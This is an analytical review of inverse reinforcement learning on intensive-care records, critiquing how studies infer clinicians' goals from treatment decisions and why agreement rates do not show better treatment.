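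The patient's history can substitute for the missing sign. If the sign stays the same throughout a stay and clinicians follow the percentages above at every step, a patient who received treatment once looks ill with probability 70%. After three treatments in a row, the probability is 93%. Sun and Tang's state includes this kind of information because a recurrent neural network summarises all earlier measurements and treatments. However, infusions often continue by default, so a model given the last treatment may learn to repeat it. The reward may then reflect a preference for continuity when clinicians were only following habit.

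*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding* (2025) proves that hidden context makes the reward term of the Bellman equation unidentifiable from observational data alone, then corrects the term using recorded proxies for the context. The correction requires an invertibility condition, which roughly means that the proxies must be distributed differently under each hidden state. The nurse's note would qualify because it reads differently for the two kinds of patient. The method corrects the expected value of recorded rewards, so an analyst without them would have to adapt it.

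Some confounders are hidden from the clinicians too, such as a pump fault that changes both the recorded dose and the patient's blood pressure. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates these from confounders the expert can see, and notes that if the noise they cause is correlated across all time steps, nobody can distinguish it from what the expert intended. A hidden factor may also be more or less common at another hospital, and according to *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (2021), such a change can make expert data useless for imitation.

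### Many clinicians in one file

Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, describe their hospital trajectories as "presumably optimal". Records from a real unit mix decisions made by senior and junior doctors, on good and bad nights, and by clinicians who disagree with each other. If a ward treats 80% of unwell patients, that rate could come from two equal groups of clinicians, one treating 98% and the other 62%. The groups' log-odds of treating are 3.89 and 0.49, which average 2.19, but the pooled rate gives 1.39, so pooling makes the clinicians look less committed to treatment than they are on average. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management*, identify clinical situations where doctors' choices differ widely. A single reward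 is least trustworthy in those situations.

Fitting a separate reward for each clinician can account for differences in their aims, but it requires the record to identify who made each decision, and a patient passes through several shifts. It also assumes that clinicians see similar patients. If senior doctors get the sickest patients, their fitted rewards will differ from other doctors' rewards for reasons unrelated to their aims.

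Splitting by outcome, for instance by keeping only survivors, is worse. In the bedside example, clinicians treated 63% of all patients but only 58% of the survivors, because those who looked ill died more often. A file of survivors also contains no deaths, so it can't be used to estimate how treatment affects survival.

Bovenzi and colleagues instead split the stays by how closely their decisions match those of other clinicians. They fit a reward to all stays, score each stay by how far its decisions fall short of the best action under that reward, drop the worst-scoring stays and refit. This assumes that the consensus is good and that the first reward is roughly right, and they acknowledge both limits. Hidden severity breaks the second assumption. In the bedside example, most patients with the same record received treatment, so the untreated ones would look like departures from the consensus.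 But 84% of the untreated patients did not look ill, and leaving them untreated was the better decision.

Other methods learn several rewards at once and work out which stays belong to which. The usual algorithm, expectation-maximisation, alternates between two steps:

1. For each stay, compute the probability that it came from each reward's policy.
2. Refit each reward, weighting the stays by those probabilities.

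With the two groups above, an unwell patient who received treatment at all five decisions has a 91% probability of belonging to the first group. After a single decision the probability is 61%, so short stays provide little evidence of which group a patient belongs to. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *LiMIIRL*, start the algorithm from a clustering of the demonstrations and prove that this gives nearly optimal reward functions if the kinds of behaviour are sufficiently distinct. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) also infers the number of reward functions, and its experiments show that assuming too many or too few affects the results.

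These methods generally assume one reward for the whole stay, but a doctor's priority may change from raising blood pressure to weaning the patient off the drug used to raise it. Islam's THEMES divides each trajectory into segments with their own rewards. It predicted decisions better than fixed-reward methods on three clinical datasets. Its successor, HALIDE, ranks demonstrations by quality, and adding the weaker ones without the ranking made its results worse.

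None of these methods can determine from the choices alone whether a cluster reflects a clinician's aims or a patient's condition. If each stay in the bedside example included several decisions, the methods would produce one cluster with a treatment rate of 88% and another with 38%. An analyst could easily mistake these for aggressive and cautious doctors, although the same doctors treated both groups. If the records identify clinicians, the analyst can check how each doctor's patients divide between the clusters. If the proportions are about the same for every doctor, the clusters probably reflect differences between patients.

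## What has been inferred from clinicians' records

Every reward that researchers have fitted to hospital records is open to doubts like these, but how much they matter depends on the claim. To show what clinicians want, researchers have to rule out other rewards that explain the same decisions. To show that a model predicts what clinicians will do, they have to test it on decisions kept out of the fit and compare it with a behavioral clone. To show that they have found better treatment, they need evidence about what happens to patients.

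### Weights on a few clinical measures

The smallest reward function inferred from clinicians' records has three values, one for each level of HbA1c, a blood measure of average sugar levels. Asoh, Shiro and colleagues estimated it in *An Application of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Medical Records of Diabetes Treatment* (2013), using the records of heart patients at the University of Tokyo Hospital. They kept 801 sequences of at least 25 visits, about a month apart, classified HbA1c as normal, medium or severe, and grouped the prescriptions into 38 drug combinations. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assigned a reward of 0.98 to the medium level and 0.01 to each of the others.

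Taken literally, the inferred reward implies that the doctors did not want their patients to reach a normal level. Asoh and colleagues call this counter-intuitive. They suggest that many patients arrived at the medium level and that keeping them there was the best the doctors could hope for. They also suspect that their model was too simple and ignored differences between doctors and between patients.

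Their formula suggests a duller explanation. The usual soft-optimal rule compares the actions available in the patient's present state. Theirs, as printed, divides by a sum over all states as well as all actions, so it favours a reward that predicts how common each state is. Suppose that all 38 drug combinations worked equally well, so that prescriptions revealed nothing about goals, and that the rewarded state was worth 1 more than the other two. The formula would still prefer a reward on the medium level, by about the margin they report:

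| Level that carries the reward | Share of visits | Log-likelihood per visit if all drugs were equal | Log-likelihood per visit, from the reported totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 17.8% | −5.01 | −4.97 |
| Medium | 65.0% | −4.54 | −4.46 |
| Severe | 17.2% | −5.02 | −5.06 |

The inferred reward therefore probably reflects how many patients were at the medium level. The best policy under that reward gave four drug groups to medium patients and only one to severe patients, and Asoh and colleagues concede that it did not closely resemble the doctors' policy. They claim to have explored what doctors want and describe the results as preliminary. The study's design doesn't support claims about goals, prediction or better treatment.

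Yu and colleagues fitted seven reward weights to 707 MIMIC admissions in which ventilated patients received the sedative propofol. Every ten minutes the clinician chose whether the ventilator was on and which of four sedation levels to use. Yu and colleagues took the parts of the reward from guidelines for removing the breathing tube at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, so they only had to infer the weights, which add up to 1, from the MIMIC records, which came from Boston. Max-margin feature matching did not converge, so they switched to a Bayesian method.

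| Part of the reward | Inferred weight |
|---|---|
| Vital signs within a safe range | 0.26 |
| Penalty for sharp changes in vital signs | 0.06 |
| Taking the patient off the ventilator | 0.18 |
| Each further step off the ventilator | 0.12 |
| Penalty for being off it when oxygen readings miss the guideline | 0.08 |
| Each further step on the ventilator | 0.28 |
| Penalty for putting the patient back on it | 0.02 |

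One study concludes that doctors give priority to keeping vital signs stable and limiting time on the ventilator. But its printed reward formula adds 0.28, the largest weight, for each step on the ventilator, although the text calls this time a cost. If the formula is right, the inferred reward favours leaving patients on the ventilator.

The agreement figures suggest that the formula is right. Yu and colleagues also tried equal weights and three random sets. All three random sets gave more reward for a step off the ventilator than for a step on it, and their policies agreed with the doctors' ventilation decisions only 35% to 46% of the time. The equal and inferred weights did not, and their policies agreed more than 99% of the time. The lowest inferred weight is odd because it is for failed removal of the breathing tube, which few doctors would consider their least important concern.

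On 141 test admissions, the policy from the inferred weights matched the doctors' combined decision 53.9% of the time, compared with 53.5% for the policy from equal weights. Two very different sets of weights therefore explain the decisions about equally well. Age, heart rate and respiratory rate were the most important features in both policies. Yu and colleagues offer this as evidence of what clinicians attend to, but the equal weights were not inferred from the clinicians' decisions.

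The 99.7% agreement on ventilation is less impressive than it appears, because the test admissions average more than 1,000 ten-minute steps each. If doctors changed ventilation twice per patient, a rule that never changed it would agree 99.8% of the time.

*Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* lists the assumptions behind clinical inverse reinforcement learning, including that clinicians act near-optimally, that their reward is coherent and that the data sufficiently cover expert decisions. Yu and colleagues' results give some reason to doubt the first. Their policy matched 44.5% of sedation decisions for patients whose breathing tube came out successfully after one attempt, and 63.4% for patients who needed a tube more than once. If the inferred reward captured expert goals, one would expect a higher match rate in the first group.

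Yu and colleagues also say that their method can suggest effective new protocols and that it regulated vital signs and reintubations better than policies with fixed rewards. However, they report only agreement rates, convergence curves and the importance of each measurement, none of which shows what would have happened to patients under its policies.

In *Deep inverse reinforcement learning for sepsis treatment*, Yu, Ren and Liu (2019) used patient outcomes to build the reward. One part of their model finds the factors that most influence mortality, and inverse reinforcement learning then weights those factors to fit treatment presumed to be optimal. They conclude that future strategies should pay more attention to PaO2, the oxygen pressure in arterial blood, and PT, the time blood takes to clot. A factor can enter this reward because it predicts death, even if no clinician was trying to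 change it, so the method can't separate clinicians' goals from predictors of death. A good predictor of death is also not necessarily a good target for treatment.

### Rewards for giving a drug

Lee and colleagues asked what clinicians optimise when they choose vasopressor doses for sepsis. They scored their successor-feature network on how often its preferred dose fell into the same one of five groups as the clinician's:

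| Method | Same dose as the clinician | Clinician's dose among the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 20% | 49% |
| Plain clone | 29% | 58% |
| SCIRL | 36% | 61% |
| LSTD-μ | 39% | 69% |
| Full method | 79% | 90% |
| Clone that also predicts the next state | 80% | 91% |

The last row is the policy the full method started from, and Lee and colleagues report its score only in an appendix. Learning a reward did not improve prediction. The paper also doesn't state how often clinicians gave no vasopressor. That share is usually large in sepsis records, so without it readers can't tell whether 79% is much better than always predicting no drug.

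Lee and colleagues reply that they were not competing with the clone, because they aimed to find a reward that leads to the clinicians' policy. Unless the reward reproduces the decisions, they argue, "we may be interpreting noise". Reproducing the decisions is a reasonable minimum requirement, but if one reward meets it, so does every shaped version of that reward.

The learned reward penalised inaction and favoured high doses when blood pressure was low, heart rate was high or platelet count was low. Clinical experts judged these patterns sensible, though the paper does not report how many experts looked or what else they saw. The patterns mostly describe when clinicians give the drug, so a reader who already knows the clinicians' policy learns little about their goals. Vasopressors raise blood pressure but do not treat a low platelet count, so the platelet pattern probably reflects how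 ill the patients were. The design supports the claim that the model predicts doses about as well as behavioural cloning does, but not that it reveals clinicians' motives.

Chan and van der Schaar tested AVRIL on MIMIC patients whose condition and treatment were recorded once a day. In one task the clinician decided whether to ventilate, and in the other whether to ventilate, give antibiotics, do both or do neither. They report that AVRIL had the highest accuracy and average precision on both tasks, but the margins were narrow. On the ventilator task, the seven policies compared, including a clone, had areas under the curve (AUC) between 0.904 and 0.920. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen day with ventilation above one without it, and random guessing scores 0.5.

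One version of AVRIL's reward depended on both the patient's state and the treatment. For an otherwise average patient, the reward for ventilation rose as blood oxygen fell below the intensive-care average, which again mostly describes the clinicians' decision. Another version was a weighted sum of measurements of the patient's state, with the largest weight on blood pressure. This version is closer to describing a goal. In support, Chan and van der Schaar note that blood pressure is a well-known indicator of health, but they report no review by clinicians.

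The AVRIL paper also trained a new policy offline on the learned reward and found that it did almost as well as AVRIL's own policy. There was no control with a wrong reward, so the test doesn't show how much the reward contributed. Because nobody knows the true reward behind hospital decisions, the paper used a small gridworld to check whether AVRIL recovers the right reward.

A reward based on the consequences of treatment would be more plausible as a clinician's motive. *Learning "What-if" Explanations* weights each patient's estimated responses to the possible treatments, so a clinician could disagree with the weights without disputing the choice of drug. But the estimates will be wrong if the database omits how ill a patient looked, as in the earlier bedside example.

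### A reward that an intensivist could read

Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez wanted to produce a reward that clinicians could inspect. They adapted adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which normally has to run its policy, to the fixed MIMIC records of patients with low blood pressure. To simulate a treatment, they found recorded patients in a similar state who had received it and used what happened next to one of them. They started from a clone of the clinicians' policy so that the simulated decisions would stay close to the recorded ones.

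Intensivists interviewed for the study tended to think in ranges, such as an acceptable or a worrying blood pressure. The reward was therefore based on five measurements chosen with clinicians: blood pressure, heart rate, urine output, creatinine (a marker of kidney function) and lactate (a marker of poor oxygen supply). The method learned how to divide each measurement into low, medium and high, which gives 243 combinations, and assigned a reward to each. A penalty on small effects left about 73 combinations with rewards large enough to interpret.

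Making the reward readable reduced accuracy. Choosing among 25 combinations of vasopressor and fluid doses, the clone matched 73.7% of held-out decisions, compared with 71.1% for a policy from an unrestricted neural-network reward and 64.4% for one from the readable reward. Most errors were one dose level away, and the main mismatches came at high doses. The patients receiving those doses are probably the sickest, whose care most needs explaining.

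Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez showed the readable reward to one practising intensivist. He agreed with its general direction, which favours higher blood pressure and urine output, and its cut-off for low urine output matched his own. The cut-off for low blood pressure, about 47, was lower than he expected, but he thought it might still make sense because a doctor might act at 55 to keep a patient from reaching 47. His comment is useful because it distinguishes the state clinicians want to avoid from the point at which they act, and a clone learns only the latter.

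He also faulted some middling rewards for penalising creatinine more than blood pressure, since vasopressors and fluids can do little about creatinine. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez found that the extreme rewards were much the same each time they ran the method, while the order of the middling ones varied. The extremes are therefore stable for this method and this record, but reports on clinicians' goals should probably leave out the rest.

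The readable reward leaves out a goal described in the paper's introduction, where an intensivist who raises a patient's blood pressure also wants to keep the vasopressor dose low, and may forget to mention it. The reward depends only on five patient measurements, so it can reflect a preference for lower doses only through the drug's effects on those measurements.

The intensivist's approval is also limited evidence, because clinicians had already helped choose the five measurements and he saw no other reward for comparison. A stronger test would ask clinicians to pick the best reward from a set containing the inferred one, several others that fit the record about as well, and one fitted to shuffled decisions, without telling them which is which. None of the studies described here reports such a test. Without one, this study supports only the claim that the method can produce a reward whose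 main features an expert recognises.

### Several hospitals and other sources

Most of these results come from one Boston hospital. The 2022 review *State of the Art of Machine Learning–Enabled Clinical Decision Support* found six papers on treatment decisions in intensive care, two of which used inverse reinforcement learning. All six used US records, and five used MIMIC. Most of the studies in this section use a version of MIMIC that covers 2001 to 2012, so the inferred rewards reflect how staff at that hospital worked more than a decade ago.

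Islam used records from the Mayo Clinic and a health system called CCHS as well as MIMIC. The task was to predict treatment decisions related to preventing septic shock, a dangerous fall in blood pressure caused by sepsis. One method assumed a single reward for all stays. Another, EM-EDM, sorted the stays into clusters with different rewards. Their AUCs were:

| Method | MIMIC | CCHS | Mayo Clinic |
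|---|---|---|---|
| Clone | 0.502 | 0.500 | 0.504 |
| One reward for all stays | 0.635 | 0.553 | 0.640 |
| One reward for each cluster | 0.779 | 0.605 | 0.597 |

Several rewards clearly helped on MIMIC, but the results were mixed on CCHS and Mayo. Islam attributes the difference to size, since those two datasets are about a tenth as large. A bigger concern is that the clone did no better than chance at all three sites, whereas Chan and van der Schaar's clone had an AUC above 0.9 on the ventilator task. Either Islam's task is much harder or the clone was poorly trained, and if it was poorly trained, beating it means little.

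On the Mayo data, the cloning baseline had an average precision of 0.038 and a reinforcement learning baseline had 0.497, although neither ranked decisions better than chance. A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the share of positive cases, so the two scores should have been similar. Islam probably calculated them in different ways.

Islam interprets the better predictions from clustering as evidence that different rewards guided treatment in different stays. The clusters may instead reflect differences between patients, so the test supports only the claim that clustering improves prediction, and mainly on MIMIC. CCHAL, a newer method in the same dissertation, also learns from stays that ended badly and gives more weight to decisions on which experts and non-experts differ. Islam reports that it outperformed the earlier methods at prediction on all three clinical datasets.

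Other recent work looks beyond recorded choices for evidence of clinicians' goals. *OMG-RL* (2024) learns a reward offline for treatment with heparin, a drug that prevents clots. It argues that rewards based on a single clotting test, as in much earlier work, leave out factors that clinicians consider. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (2026) uses clinicians' notes. It treats a reward as an imperfect observation of the underlying objective and warns that offline policies depend heavily on the reward used to train them. Notes seem promising because they sometimes give a reason for a decision and may mention how ill a patient looked, but they are written for colleagues and for the file, so some reasons will be missing.

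### Why agreement does not show better treatment

Most of these studies judge their policies by how often they agree with clinicians. This is a sensible way to measure prediction, but it cannot show that a policy would treat patients better than the clinicians did. A policy that always agreed with them would get the same results, and any disagreement counts as an error even if the policy was right.

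Overall agreement also hides how well a policy matches clinicians on the decisions that matter most. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez note that clinicians choose some doses far more often than others, and they show which doses their policies confuse. A fair comparison would also include a rule that repeats the previous decision, which would be very hard to beat in Yu and colleagues' ventilator data.

Claiming that a new policy improves treatment requires estimating its outcomes, and these records may contain too little evidence for that. If a policy always takes its preferred action, importance sampling gives weight only to stays in which the clinicians made the same choice every time. Lee and colleagues' policy agreed with clinicians on 79% of decisions, and each stay had up to 20 decisions. If disagreements occurred at random, only 0.9% of 20-decision stays would agree throughout, or about 32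 of roughly 3,580 test patients. With half-hour decisions and 64.4% agreement, as for the readable reward, fewer than one day-long stay in a billion would agree throughout.

In practice, agreement comes in runs, so more stays than this would still count after weighting. Most would probably be patients who never needed the drug, and they provide no evidence on how to dose it. Fitted Q-evaluation avoids the weights but has the extrapolation problem described earlier.

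The remaining step is a prospective test, in which researchers choose the policy before collecting the data. None of the clinical studies described here reports one, but Islam did test a learned policy in a classroom. Students using a tutoring system chose how to work through each problem, and the system overrode a choice only when it differed from the policy's. These students did better on the final test than students who used the system without adaptive guidance. After adjustment for starting scores, they also did better than students under a conservative Q-learning policy trained on far more data. The new policy overrode students less than half as often as the conservative Q-learning policy.

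A policy for sepsis would need a much more cautious trial. Hospitals could begin with a silent trial, in which the system records its prediction for each new patient but nobody sees it until clinicians have decided. This would test how well the system predicts current practice without risk to patients, but not whether the policy's advice was better, since nobody would have followed it.

### The case for rewards as explanations

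Several of these researchers don't intend their policies to be used to treat patients. Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez say theirs is meant to mimic clinicians and suggest a plausible reward that people can inspect. Since many rewards can fit the same decisions, they look for one that clinicians can understand. They call the result a starting point for defining rewards and say experts will notice if it makes no sense. The intensivist who reviewed it said it gave him more confidence in choosing a reward for reinforcement learning.

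This defence answers the objections about outcomes. Explaining past decisions requires no importance weights or trial, and low agreement matters less if the reward is accurate about a few important states. Zhang and colleagues similarly limit their treatment recommendations to a small set of situations in which clinicians choose very differently, because complete strategies are hard for clinicians to check.

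But a readable explanation can be wrong. The ward's anchored and shifted rewards fit the record equally well, and both are short enough for a clinician to read. An expert would reject the anchored one only because of prior beliefs about what doctors are supposed to want, which come from outside the record. If those beliefs decide which reward is kept, the record provides less of the evidence for it than the study suggests.

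The defence also no longer holds once someone optimises a policy on the reward, which Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez mention as a possible future use. The policy could then exploit an error that an intensivist had dismissed as a small oddity in the middle of the table. A reward published as an explanation should come with a warning against optimising a policy on it, or with the tests that this use requires.

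Disagreement between clinicians and a model may be more informative than either the choices or the reward alone. Work on the AI Clinician and the consensus-based method of Bovenzi and colleagues largely treats departures from the learned policy or the consensus as mistakes. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) instead uses clinicians' overrides of a system's recommendations to correct the system, and measures success by a fall in overrides due to better advice. Ireddy and Kovalchuk use inverse reinforcement learning to infer how doctors think when they judge a system's estimates of a patient's diabetes risk.

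When a clinician overrides a system's recommendation, they choose between two specific options for one patient, so the override is more direct evidence of a preference than a choice with unrecorded alternatives. It doesn't show whether the clinician wanted something different or had information that the system lacked. A hospital could distinguish these cases by recording a short reason with each override, at least when clinicians have time to give one.
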